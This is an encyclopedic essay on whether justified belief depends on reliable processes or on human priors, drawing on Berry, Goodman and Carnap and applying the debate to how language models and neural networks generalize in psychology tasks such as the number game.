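# Process reliability or human priors as the standard of justified belief, for people and for learned models

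## Justified belief, prior probabilities and learned models

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, asks what makes a belief justified. A justified belief meets the epistemic standard for holding it, and it can meet that standard and still be false: a traveller who reads the departure board and believes that the train leaves at nine is justified even on a day when the board has a fault. Philosophers disagree about the standard. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Epistemic sentimentalism, a view due to the philosopher Sharon Berry, holds that the starting assumptions a thinker may reason from depend partly on what human beings find compelling. (The name also belongs to an unrelated view, which Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic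 Reason-Responsiveness*, defends: that emotions such as guilt can justify evaluative beliefs.)

The two standards seldom give different results for people, who find their own starting assumptions compelling and are served fairly well by them. Learned models are systems, especially neural networks, that get their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. The standards can give different results for these models because they may generalize in ways that nobody finds natural.

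In the number game, a psychology task, participants see a few numbers produced by an unknown program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 258 psychology experiments used to test 50 language models, compares people's and models' answers on whether 41 is likely after 15, 39 and 35. Two of 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered ten times and said yes every time, always on the ground that 41 is odd, like the earlier numbers. Wu and colleagues picked this trial because the gap was so wide, so it doesn't show how often models and people disagree. It does illustrate how they disagree, with people hedging between a rule (odd numbers) and a resemblance (numbers in the teens and thirties), while the models settle on the first compact rule that fits.

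The nine people who doubted and the three models were given the same three numbers, and none of them made a logical error. Which group is justified depends partly on what "justified" means. Cowan distinguishes two senses. A belief may be justified because the believer violates no epistemic obligation in holding it, or because it rests on something that makes it probable. Both groups could be justified in the first sense even if only one has a ground that makes its answer probable.

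### Credence, priors and a small update

Much of the debate uses terms from Bayesian epistemology, which replaces all-or-nothing belief with credence, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1. A prior is the set of credences a thinker has before taking some evidence into account. Credences must obey the laws of probability, so a thinker's credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, add up to 1. When the thinker learns evidence E, they conditionalize, which means that their new credence in a hypothesis H is their old credence in H given E.

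new credence in H = old credence in (H and E) ÷ old credence in E

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating on evidence in two steps. The thinker sets the credence of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If one remaining possibility had twice the credence of another before the evidence, it still has twice the credence afterwards.

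In a simplified number game with two hypotheses, a program draws at random either from the 50 odd numbers between 1 and 100 or from the 25 whole numbers from 15 to 39. The chance of getting exactly 15, 39 and 35 is (1/50)³ on the odd-number hypothesis and (1/25)³ on the interval hypothesis, so the data favour the interval by eight to one for any observer. Since 41 can appear only if the odd-number hypothesis is true, a thinker's credence that 41 belongs equals their credence in that hypothesis.

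| Prior credence in "odd numbers" | Credence after 15, 39, 35 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 |

Three thinkers who see the same numbers and update by the same rule end up doubtful, undecided and certain. The lower two rows have counterparts in experimental results. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, fitted a much larger Bayesian model of this kind to answers in the number game. The fit was best when the share of the prior given to arithmetical rules, rather than intervals, was 0.9 for people and 1 for GPT-o1-mini, an older OpenAI model. But a variant that ignores priors and selects the hypothesis under which the examples are most probable matched GPT-o1-mini's answers better than the fitted model did (a divergence of 0.42 against 0.49, where 0 is a perfect match). So a prior can conveniently describe how a network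 answers even if the network doesn't weigh any hypotheses.

A prior may be reasonable because earlier evidence supports it. But that evidence supported it only given a still earlier prior, and so on back to the ur-prior, the credences a thinker has before any evidence. The problem of the priors is the question of which ur-priors are unreasonable, beyond those that break the laws of probability, and why.

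### Why the data cannot choose the prior

More evidence seems unlikely to remove the need to answer the question. In the number game, 15, 39 and 35 fit many rules besides "odd". For example, each is two less than a prime number, and each is also one more than twice a prime. The number 41 fits only the first of these two rules, so adding it as a fourth example would eliminate the second. Countless other rules would still fit all four numbers but give different predictions for the next one.

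Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this point. The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* define an object as "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. A thousand observed green emeralds are therefore also a thousand grue emeralds. The generalizations that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue fit these observations equally well, yet the second implies that every emerald still in the ground is blue. Conditionalization cannot favor either one, because both predicted each observation with certainty. Their probabilities grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays what it was in the prior. Goodman replied to the complaint that "grue" is rigged because its definition mentions a time. He argued that someone whose basic words were "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" could make the same complaint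 about "green", since they would need to mention a time to define it.

Nearly everyone dismisses grue. Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic nevertheless makes it harder to suspect that some undiscovered principle excludes it, because the competing priors in that work are all fairly sensible. Suppose we draw balls from an urn, each black or white, and start with the same credence in every possible sequence of colours, which looks perfectly neutral. After any number of black draws, exactly two sequences remain for the draws up to and including the next one, one ending in black and one in white, and they have equal weight. The credence that the next ball is black is therefore 1/2 after one black ball and still 1/2 after a million. This prior rules out learning from experience, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* shows in detail.

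Carnap therefore spread credence differently, and found that he had a whole continuum of ways to do it. A single number, λ (lambda), indexes them. With one property at stake, and b black balls among n draws, the credence that the next ball is black is

(b + λ/2) ÷ (n + λ)

A small λ means fast learning. After ten black balls in ten draws, λ = 0 gives a credence of 1, or certainty, while λ = 2 gives 11/12, λ = 10 gives 3/4, and λ = 100 gives about 0.55. As λ grows without limit, the credence approaches 1/2 and the evidence ceases to have any effect. The extremes look wrong, but it is unclear what would make 2 right and 3 wrong. Carnap came to regard the choice as practical. A scientist may change inductive methods, he wrote, "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected that if experience is to decide which λ works best, the test for what works best needs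 its own justification. Berry, in *External World Skepticism, Confidence and Psychologism about the Problem of Priors*, observes that a thinker must either settle on some rate of learning or give up learning from experience.

The problem is just as bad when there is nothing to learn from yet. Berry borrows an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a version of Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 0 and 4 metres long. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the side is at most 1 metre is 1/4. But the cube's volume is between 0 and 64 cubic metres, and a side of at most 1 metre means a volume of at most 1 cubic metre. If all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/64. (If all face areas are equally likely, it is 1/16.) The same ignorance therefore yields credences that differ by a factor of sixteen, depending on whether we spread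 probability evenly over lengths or over volumes.

### The subjective and objective Bayesian answers

Subjective Bayesians accept all this and conclude that every coherent prior is permissible. On their view, the nine doubters and the three models may both be beyond criticism. This permissiveness is a serious drawback. Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, describes "irrational Ira", who begins life certain that the moon is made of green cheese and is otherwise perfectly coherent. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so Ira must stay certain whatever evidence astronauts bring back. Ira might also have priors on which each green emerald makes the next one less likely to be green, and subjective Bayesians must permit those too.

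The standard defence appeals to theorems on the merging of opinions. Under certain conditions, two thinkers who share an unlimited stream of evidence must be certain that their credences will converge, so the influence of their starting points should disappear. The conditions fail for the thinker in the last row of the table, who gave the interval no credence and so will not converge with anyone who gave it some. Convergence may also take too long, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a theorem about infinitely many numbers does not help someone who must decide about 41 after seeing three.

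Objective Bayesians add constraints. The most popular is the principle of indifference, under which a thinker should treat possibilities alike when the evidence favors none of them. The cube is the classic problem for this principle. Roger White argues that the paradox depends on two judgements of evidential symmetry, one about lengths and one about volumes, and that at least one of them must be mistaken. Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes looked for a prior that stays the same when the unit or the coordinate changes. For a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres, their method gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is at most 2. It gives no probability for the cube as Berry states it, because the method weights each length by its inverse, and those weights sum to infinity when sides can shrink towards 0.

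Beddor raises a problem that would remain even if someone solved the paradox. Before any evidence, nothing favors a world where induction works over a world where it fails, so indifference requires equal credence in both. A mine full of green emeralds is then no evidence about the color of the next one, which is the same result as Carnap's immovable 1/2. Weaker constraints rule out too little. For example, a rule that reserves credence 1 for necessary truths forbids Ira's certainty about the cheese but allows a credence of 0.99. Beddor also asks why these constraints hold and not others, and reliabilism and sentimentalism respond differently. Beddor appeals to whether a prior tracks the truth, while Berry denies that there need be any deep principle behind the acceptable priors and appeals partly to human psychology.

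### Three things people call a model's "prior"

Any method that learns from examples faces the same problem as the thinker looking at the emeralds. The no-free-lunch theorem in learning theory is a precise version of this problem. A method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data. Researchers often call this bias the model's prior, but they also use "prior" for at least two other things, and a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

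A network's architecture and training procedure bias it before it has seen any data. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught new categories of invented objects to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network, a kind of neural network for images. In the easier version of the task, with a label on only one of six training pairs, the children scored 100 percent when shape defined the category and the network scored 53 percent, where guessing gives 50. When size defined it, the children scored 69 percent and the network 91. The comparison was imperfect because the network also received a signal indicating whether each unlabelled pair belonged together, while the experimenter told the children only to look. This signal may explain part of the network's lead on size, and it makes the network's failure on shape more striking.

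Training can change such biases in artificial networks. When a picture combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, human adults identify it by shape about 96 percent of the time. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks trained on images that mimic how a child's eyesight develops come close to the human range.

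A trained language model also has expectations before it sees a prompt. These are a prior relative to the conversation but a posterior relative to training, since they result from an immense quantity of text and further training. They resemble an adult's background opinions much more than an ur-prior. The three models' readiness to settle on "odd numbers" is an example, though we cannot tell from their answers alone whether it comes from the architecture, the text or later training on problems with neat solutions.

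Finally, "prior" may refer to the hypotheses a designer allowed. Bazigaran and Sohn's Bayesian model contains simple arithmetical rules and every interval between 1 and 100. It leaves out compound rules such as "two less than a prime", so these have credence 0, and no sequence of numbers could raise it. Anyone can read and extend such a list, but changing a network's inductive bias takes a new architecture or a new round of training. Finding out a trained model's inductive bias takes experiments much like those psychologists run on people.

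### The model's state and the user's belief

Suppose a student asks one of these models the question about 41 and comes to believe that 41 is likely. Her belief and the network state behind the model's answer, if that state amounts to a belief at all, need separate assessments, because either can meet the standard without the other. A person who reads a good thermometer forms a justified belief about the temperature, even though the thermometer has no beliefs. Conversely, a model might process its evidence correctly while the student, who has watched it fail at such puzzles all week, trusts it only because its answer matches her own view.

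A reliabilist would judge the network's state by how often its way of generalizing leads to the truth, which depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. According to Bazigaran and Sohn, the researchers who built the number game data set took every group of examples from one of 79 concepts, which they had made by applying mathematical functions to categories such as the odd numbers, the squares and the primes. A strong tendency to generalize by rules suits that environment. It would do worse with a program that reported the ages of the guests at a student party, where numerical closeness is the better guide. The same tendency could therefore count as reliable over one range of cases and unreliable over another.

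A sentimentalist would ask instead whether the network starts from assumptions that people find acceptable. The sentimentalist would judge the student's belief by her own assumptions, including the ordinary one that a source which has usually been right about something will continue to be. Her trust in a model with a good record could then be justified by human standards even if the model's way of generalizing would not be.

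## The argument that human priors set the standard

Berry came to epistemic sentimentalism through the sceptical question of what entitles anyone to be confident about the parts of the world they have not seen. Suppose that everything more than n metres away from you is pea soup, for some number n. As you walk, the soup ahead forms into streets, trees and people, and into the light that seems to come from them, so you would never notice. Berry calls this hypothesis PEASOUP, and the 2019 paper that sets out sentimentalism tries to explain why we may dismiss it.

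Philosophers discuss the hypothesis that we are brains in vats more often than they discuss PEASOUP. Hilary Putnam and David Chalmers have replied that a brain in a vat would mostly believe truths, because its word "tree" would refer to the trees of its simulated world. The same reply to PEASOUP is hard to believe, because "Mount Everest" surely doesn't refer to soup that would turn into a mountain if you went to look.

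### The dilemma about pea soup

Sceptics can aim at belief or at confidence. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets should be extremely confident that it will lose, and should sell it for next to nothing. Many philosophers nevertheless deny that she is justified in believing outright that it will lose. If our belief in Everest had only this defect, few people would mind. Berry is concerned with the more disturbing claim that we may not even give Everest's existence a high credence. (The milder puzzle survives. Quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that a giraffe will appear in this room within five seconds, so one might appear, so perhaps nobody knows that none will. Berry leaves this to a general theory of how belief relates to credence.)

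The case for the disturbing claim is a dilemma modelled on Hume's argument against induction. If we are justified in a high credence that PEASOUP is false, the justification comes either from experience or a priori (independently of experience). Experience seems unable to provide it. Everything we have observed is compatible with soup beyond some larger radius, so our observations count against PEASOUP only if we were already confident that a world that looked like this would not be soup further out. A priori justification also seems unavailable, because PEASOUP could have been true, and it seems dogmatic to be sure how the universe is arranged before looking at any of it. So we are not justified in a high credence that PEASOUP is false, or in anything that implies its falsity, such as the existence of Everest.

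Some philosophers think that seeing a red ball may justify us in believing not only that it is red but also that our eyes are not deceiving us. Berry cites John Hawthorne's probabilistic argument against this. Suppose your credence is 0.6 that a ball will look red and be red, 0.1 that it will look red without being red, and 0.3 that it won't look red at all. The statement "if the ball looks red, it is red" is trivially true when the ball doesn't look red, so your credence in it is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. When the ball does look red, you rule out the 0.3 case, and your credence in the statement falls to 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Looking at the ball has therefore made you slightly less sure that its appearance is trustworthy.

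Stewart Cohen makes a similar point with an example in which a boy and his father see a red table in a shop, and the boy worries that it is really a white table under red lights. It would be odd for the father to look at the table, conclude that it is red and infer that there are no red lights shining on it. He could sensibly say that furniture shops hardly ever use such lights, but he would then be relying on a prior.

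Berry therefore accepts that the confidence has to be a priori, and denies that there is anything wrong with that.

### Why every coherent prior must gamble

A sceptic who forbids confidence in anything that lacks a supporting argument forbids too much. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts "A" and "if A then B" but won't accept B until someone adds a premise saying that B follows. He then wants another premise to connect the enlarged set to B, and so on without end. If we may draw the inference at all, we must at some point be allowed to draw it without further argument. Most sceptics will therefore exempt logic and ban only unsupported confidence in contingent claims, those that could have been true or false.

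Nobody who obeys the laws of probability can comply with this narrower ban. Berry considers a series of claims: the first US president, if there is one, likes peanut butter; the second US president, if there is one, likes peanut butter; and so on. With n such claims there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, all possible. Exactly one must hold, so a coherent thinker's credences in them add up to 1, and at least one combination gets a credence of 1/2ⁿ or less. Before learning anything about presidents, the thinker must therefore have a credence of at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ that this combination does not hold. With 20 claims, the thinker's credence that it does hold is less than one in a million, and with 30, less than one in a billion.

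This result does only limited damage to the sceptic. A thinker who spreads credence evenly over the combinations is confident only that each very detailed story is false, which implies nothing about pea soup. But the result does show that a priori confidence in contingent claims isn't a fault in itself, so the sceptic has to say what is wrong with confidence in this particular claim.

Assuming in advance that the world is not pea soup seems arbitrary. The assumption is true, but it is equally true that the elements fall into the periodic table, and nobody thinks we may assume that in advance. If we may assume one and not the other, there should be a reason, and the fact that soup strikes us as implausible hardly seems to be one. We might say that a soup world lacks uniformity, but grue and Carnap's λ, discussed in the previous section, suggest that a general account of uniformity will be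 hard to find.

Berry (2012), in *Default reasonableness and the mathoids*, examines a more ambitious attempt by David Enoch and Joshua Schechter. They hold that we may rely on a method if we need it for a project that no rational thinker can decline, such as understanding the world, and if the project is bound to fail wherever the method fails. Their main example is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever hypothesis would best account for the evidence. Berry's counterexample is a thinker who reasons this way but starts out convinced that the world is orderly for five feet around and soup beyond that. In such a world this thinker succeeds and we fail, so the project can succeed where our method fails. Enoch and Schechter could exclude the soup world by restricting the test to worlds fairly similar to ours. But the periodic table holds in those worlds too, so the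 restricted test would also permit us to assume chemistry.

Berry responds to failures like these by asking why there has to be a principle, rather than searching for a better one. On Berry's account, answering the sceptic means finding a credible way to resist the argument, not converting the sceptic. The argument depends on the assumption that acceptable priors must have something deep in common. If we have independent reason to doubt that assumption, our inability to name the common feature is no evidence against our priors.

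### The argument from mathematical proof

Berry's independent reason comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The one-step argument "the standard axioms of set theory are true, therefore Fermat's Last Theorem is true" is valid, since the axioms imply the theorem. But it isn't a proof, and nobody could come to know the theorem through it. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, gives knowledge because it leads from accepted premises to the theorem by steps that people find obvious or that trained mathematicians can break down into obvious ones.

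Reliability can't distinguish an obvious step from the single leap, because neither could ever lead from a truth to a falsehood. Berry's earlier paper illustrates this with the mathoids, imaginary people who were secretly modified in first grade so that Fermat's Last Theorem and some other theorems seem as obvious to them as 0 + 1 = 1 does to us. Their beliefs are true and support one another, and the method behind them cannot fail, but many philosophers still feel that the mathoids don't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

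Some reliabilists readily say that they do. Berry answers them with the example of doctoroids, whom we engineer to find the truths of medicine obvious so that they can skip six years of medical school. As soon as doctoroids wonder how smoking affects people, they find it obvious that smoking causes cancer. If reliability and coherence are enough, doctoroids know this a priori. Berry argues that this is a very strange thing to have to accept, but doesn't insist that it is false.

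A more promising explanation appeals to concepts. Christopher Peacocke holds that having a concept partly consists in finding certain inferences compelling. Someone who won't infer B from "A" and "if A then B" arguably doesn't have the concept *if*, and anyone who has it needs no further argument for the inference. A proof would then be an argument made of steps that anyone with the relevant concepts must find compelling. The leap to Fermat's Last Theorem isn't such a step, because many people understand numbers but don't find it compelling.

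Paul Boghossian pointed out that this account has trouble with concepts that "pack too much in". Berry constructs one, the concept of a *schnumber*, from the following claims:

1. The schnumbers satisfy the Peano axioms, the usual axioms of arithmetic.
2. No proper initial segment of the schnumbers satisfies those axioms. (In other words, we can't cut the sequence short and still have a structure that obeys them.)
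3. Fermat's Last Theorem is true of the schnumbers.

The concept is coherent, because the ordinary natural numbers satisfy all three claims. Creatures who have it can prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Any structure that satisfies the Peano axioms begins with an exact copy of the natural numbers. By claim 2, that copy can't be only part of the schnumbers, so the schnumbers are a copy of the natural numbers. By claim 3, the theorem holds for the schnumbers, so it also holds for the natural numbers, because the same arithmetic is true of a copy and its original. If having a concept entitled us to believe the claims that define it, these creatures would know Fermat's Last Theorem, but their argument seems no better than the single leap.

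Someone might reply that *schnumber* is a defective concept because claim 3 already follows from the other two. Berry answers that our own mathematical concepts are redundant too. We find it obvious both that mathematical induction works and that every non-empty set of natural numbers has a least member, although either principle could replace the other. Berry adds that the redundancy is easy to remove. If we change claim 1 to "if Fermat's Last Theorem is true of the schnumbers, then they satisfy the Peano axioms", dropping claim 3 would change the concept.

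Boghossian's own solution is that concepts entitle us only to conditional claims, such as "if there are numbers, they satisfy the Peano axioms". Berry objects that when mathematicians use the real numbers to prove something about the whole numbers, they don't conclude that it holds *if* there are real numbers. They must at least know that their axioms are consistent, which the conditional claims don't establish. One could also restrict conceptual truths to claims that follow from our basic assumptions by a short argument. But what counts as short depends on how fast human beings think, and the principled explanation wasn't supposed to depend on such facts.

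Berry concludes that no deeper explanation is needed. Human beings happen to find it obvious that the Peano axioms are coherent, but not that they remain coherent with Fermat's Last Theorem added. Arguments that break a result down into obvious steps are useful to us, and we call them proofs. A species with more mathematical insight would find different steps obvious, and so would count different arguments as proofs.

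In the mathematical case, every candidate step is perfectly reliable, so something other than reliability has to separate good steps from bad ones. Some priors, however, lead to the truth far more often than others, so a reliabilist can appeal to that difference when judging them. Berry's example does establish that a respectable epistemic notion can depend partly on human psychology, and Berry claims only that this gives "some motivation" for treating priors in the same way.

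### "Justified" as a word like "edible"

Berry's positive account begins with the psychological claim that people largely agree in their priors, which combine a feeling for symmetry, a preference for simple theories and a willingness to learn from experience. Berry sees nothing special about this mixture. Evolution produced it because it was useful enough and easy enough to build into a brain. It leads to the truth fairly often in the actual world, but so would various other mixtures.

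Creatures who share their priors will find it useful to have a word for arguments that get from experience to a conclusion using only those priors. On Berry's account, "justified" is such a word, and it resembles "edible" and "handful". Bread, oysters and honey have nothing deep in common except that people can digest them and live on them, and we care about the category because we eat. Whether a mushroom is edible is still a matter of fact, and someone who feels sure about it can be wrong, just as a person can be wrong about whether a belief is justified.

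If justification depends on human psychology, it seems that we could make absurd beliefs justified by changing people's minds with a drug. Berry replies that "justified" is rigid, meaning that its application in every possible situation depends on how people are in the actual world. If everyone in some other possible world expected unobserved emeralds to be blue, our word "justified" would not apply to their expectation, because even for them the justified priors are the ones that actual human beings use. Berry suggests that "edible" may be rigid too. That is less clear, since it sounds right to say that grass would be edible if people had the stomachs of cows, but the account of justification doesn't depend on whether "edible" is rigid.

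The comparison also removes a suspicious coincidence. If facts about acceptable priors were independent of us, it would be remarkable that evolution had given us exactly the acceptable ones. On Berry's view, evolution could not have got this wrong, because people inclined towards slightly different priors would have developed a slightly different notion of justification, and would have spoken truly when they used it. This explains why people are right about which beliefs are justified, but not why justified beliefs so often turn out true, which also depends on what the world is like.

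People's priors don't match exactly, and Berry offers two ways to allow for this. One is to say that any priors accepted by enough people are permissible, so two faultless thinkers may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The other is to say that each of us has a slightly different concept of justification and that ignoring the differences does no harm. Berry's *Metaethical Deflationism, Access Worries and Motivationally Grasped Oughts* defends the corresponding claim about moral words. Two people can sensibly argue about whether their old record shop is now a shoe shop or a restaurant, even if they would disagree about whether a food truck is a restaurant. Berry also imagines a chain of 500 cities in which the use of "fuchsia" shifts gradually, from red things in the first city to blue things in the last. People in neighbouring cities understand each other perfectly well,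 but a traveller from one end to the other would misunderstand what people there meant by the word.

Whether human priors are more like neighbouring cities or distant ones is an empirical question, and Berry cites no experiments on it. Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023), in *Intuition and Observation*, argue that scientists agree about the observations their theories have to explain, whereas mathematicians' intuitions are openly in dispute. That is a problem for a view that rests on shared intuitions, although the simple steps in Berry's example are probably among the least disputed. Priors could vary widely. In the number game, two of the eleven people thought that 41 was likely. If two in eleven are "sufficiently many", both answers are justified and the standard does little to decide between them. If two are too few, their answer is unjustified because most of the others disagreed, which is an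 odd reason to call it a mistake.

### Removing our bad habits

Any starting assumption that people naturally find attractive is acceptable on the account so far, which Berry calls simple psychologism. This is too generous. People are prone to the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely, and some of our priors may be just as bad without breaking any law of probability. Berry imagines that human beings are "looks-essentialists", inclined from the start to suppose that visible differences between people go with deep, unchangeable psychological ones. We would not want to call this assumption justified merely because it came naturally.

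Berry suggests two repairs. On one, the acceptable priors are those that we find attractive and would keep after further reflection. This resembles a step in Hume's moral theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Hume noticed that we feel more warmly towards a just neighbour than towards an equally just figure from history, yet approve of both equally, because we correct our feelings by taking up a point of view that others can share. We do this to avoid constant contradiction in conversation, not to match a standard beyond human feeling. Reflection on our priors would also lack an outside standard, so on this version a bias that every human being would keep after any amount of thought remains justified, however often it misleads us.

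The other repair uses reliability. We may discover that some part of how we naturally judge theories makes us less likely to reach true beliefs in the actual world. On this version, the acceptable priors are the ones we would get by judging theories as we naturally do, but without any such parts.

This version can admit a prior better than ours. Suppose that a preference for simple theories would by itself give odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the looks-essentialist hypothesis, and that looks-essentialism multiplies these by eight, so people start with odds of 2 to 1. Removing looks-essentialism lowers credence in the hypothesis from 2/3 to 1/5. If the hypothesis is false, the corrected prior is more accurate on this point than the one people actually start with. A creature that starts with odds of 1 to 100 is more accurate still, but its prior does not qualify, because removing a human habit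 would not give those odds.

The rule can therefore accept a prior that improves on ours by lacking one of our faults, but not one that improves on ours by including a good guess no human would make. The second case matters most for machines that find patterns people would never have thought of. Berry could have allowed such additions too, but then every sufficiently reliable prior would qualify and human psychology would no longer be part of the standard.

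This version also has technical difficulties. Berry calls it a crude sketch and mentions several. Removing either of two habits might improve our judgement while removing both made it much worse, and the sketch doesn't specify which to keep. It also isn't obvious how to divide a mind into components. Another problem is that if PEASOUP were true, our preference for a uniform world would mislead us about everything beyond the edge of the soup, so it would be a candidate for removal. The justification for our confidence that the world is not soup would then depend on how the world really is, as a reliabilist would have said from the beginning. The simple and reflective versions don't have this consequence.

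### Epistemic twin earth

Berry uses a thought experiment in ethics by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons to consider what we should say about thinkers who have better priors than ours. On moral twin earth, people resemble us but have a different balance of guilt and sympathy. When they reflect, they come to judge actions by their consequences, whereas we come to believe in duties that hold whatever the consequences. Many moral realists think that the two populations have the same concept of morality and disagree about it. A sentimentalist can say that they have different concepts and that neither need be mistaken.

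Berry describes a similar case, an epistemic twin earth. Its inhabitants might find it immediately obvious that the axioms of arithmetic imply Fermat's Last Theorem, and so count a one-line argument as a proof. Or they might start with higher credence than we do in truths such as the existence of atoms.

Suppose that an early chemical result is four times as probable if atoms exist as if they don't. A chemist on earth whose prior for atoms is 0.1 rises to about 0.31, while a chemist on twin earth whose prior is 0.9 rises to about 0.97. Both update correctly. The twin-earth chemist now believes in atoms, is right, and calls the belief "justified". The chemist on earth would say that the evidence does not yet justify it.

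Berry holds that both chemists speak the truth because they use different notions. This is the paper's most contentious claim, and Berry admits that some readers will find it unpalatable. The inhabitants of twin earth have no argument that would let them share their knowledge with us, but Berry doesn't deny that they have it, or that their priors lead to the truth more often than ours do. A reliabilist will think that this concedes everything important, because if one prior is a better guide to the truth, that prior sets the standard and the human one falls short of it. Beddor's theory, which scores priors by how reliably they track the truth, is a detailed proposal of this kind.

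### Relativism, parochialism and arbitrariness

A critic may object that if twin earth has its own notion of justification, then so do astrologers, and theirs is as good as ours. Berry replies that the notions are not equally good at leading to the truth. Astrology predicts badly no matter what anyone calls justified, and sentimentalism doesn't change that. Real astrologers are an easy case because they are humans who share most of our priors and could discover by their own standards that horoscopes fail. A community that is coherent, alien and usually mistaken is a harder case. We can truly say that its members are wrong about the world and that their beliefs are unjustified in our sense, but on Berry's view we can't add that they have misunderstood what justification is. Anyone who thinks this criticism still leaves something out has a real disagreement with Berry, but Berry doesn't hold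 the self-refuting view that every method is as good as any other.

The charge of parochialism is harder to answer. If "justified" is a human yardstick, why should we keep using it once we know that there are better ones? Justin Clarke-Doane raises a similar problem about ethics. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, but ought* not to, where "ought*" expresses some rival notion. We still have to decide what to do. Berry answers that we come to accept "I ought to do this" by settling what to do. Anyone who understands "ought" tries not to accept such a claim while leaving open whether to act on it, and does so only in rare lapses. But Berry's paper sets aside the parallel question about belief, and the answer doesn't transfer easily, because we can settle what to do by deciding but can't settle whether there are atoms that way.

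Sentimentalists have a partial answer. Our priors include a willingness to learn from experience, including about whom to trust. If we found that the people of twin earth were nearly always right about chemistry, our own standard would tell us to believe them about atoms. We would be justified in accepting their conclusions, although we could not justifiably have started from their assumptions. The same applies to the mathoids and doctoroids. Berry stipulates that nobody has told them how they acquired their intuitions, but someone who knew could reasonably accept Fermat's Last Theorem on a mathoid's word. So the human standard can still let us learn from better-equipped minds, if we have some way to check their record.

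A remaining objection is that an arbitrary standard is not a standard at all. Berry accepts that the standard is partly arbitrary and argues that we should expect this. In an ordinary discussion, a good argument starts from premises that the other person accepts. According to Berry's earlier paper, our notion of an argument that is good without qualification is probably an idealization of this, in which the other person is a normal human being. A notion with that origin will have somewhat accidental boundaries, as "handful" does, but will still be useful. This reply is quite convincing for small differences between priors, such as the choice between λ = 2 and λ = 3 in Carnap's formula, but less convincing for large ones. When we condemn someone who expects the next emerald to be blue, we seem to mean more than that they reason differently from most people. Berry can answer Beddor's question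 of why we have these constraints on priors and not others, but mostly by appealing to facts about humans.

### The talk of 2022, and learned models

Epistemic sentimentalism has a small literature. In the 2019 paper the name appears only in a footnote. Berry (2022) used it in a talk at Simon Fraser University, *Epistemic Sentimentalism*, for an alternative to both consequentialist and deontological accounts of epistemic norms (roughly, those based on good results and those based on duties). In the abstract, Berry describes Dogramaci's epistemic communism as the view's closest relative. No paper based on the talk seems to have appeared. Berry's publication list on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, includes none with that title, and Berry's later paper on ethics refers readers to the 2012 and 2019 papers for the epistemic side of the theory. There seem to be no published replies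 either. Beddor credits Berry in a footnote with connecting scepticism to the problem of the priors, but doesn't discuss Berry's solution.

The 2019 paper does not discuss learned models. It comes closest in a footnote about aliens whose priors are as good a guide to the truth as ours. According to Berry, these aliens' conclusions would have "justification*", the corresponding property defined by their own priors, rather than justification. The paper on ethics briefly mentions robots that care only about making paperclips, as beings who would express a different concept from ours if they used moral words. The mathoids are a closer parallel to a trained network, since somebody else shaped their intuitions to fit known results and they can give no argument for those intuitions. But Berry invented them to make a point about human proof, and they are still people, who share all our other priors.

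## How people use the word "justified"

Berry compares "justified" with "edible". People obviously need a word for things they can eat, but it is less obvious why they need one for beliefs that meet an epistemic standard. If a friend's belief is false or comes from an unreliable source, we can simply say so. In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, Dogramaci (2012) asks what we achieve by calling the belief "irrational" or "unjustified", which Dogramaci treats as equivalent in ordinary talk. Dogramaci's answer, epistemic communism, is that such words get people to form their beliefs by the same rules.

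### Why criticize someone who is right?

Dogramaci assumes that inquirers ultimately want true beliefs, so praising and criticizing beliefs should be useful only if it helps people get true ones. Usually it does, because we mostly call people irrational when they are straying from the truth. But it doesn't seem to help in two cases from the debate about reliabilism. Laurence BonJour's Norman has no idea that his clairvoyant visions are reliable, and many philosophers call his beliefs irrational even though the visions do lead him to the truth. Stewart Cohen's Dupe reasons as we do, and most of us would call his beliefs rational even though a demon keeps him from the truth by feeding him misleading experiences.

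People judge mathematical reasoning the same way. Rami, a mathematical clairvoyant, infers Fermat's Last Theorem directly from an elementary axiom, as Berry's mathoids do. Gottlob Frege reasoned about sets using a principle, Basic Law V, that Bertrand Russell later showed to be contradictory. Many people would call Frege's conclusions rational and Rami's irrational, even though Rami's inference cannot lead him to a false conclusion and Frege's did. Some people hesitate over these verdicts, but Dogramaci finds it puzzling that so many of us are even tempted to criticize Rami or Norman.

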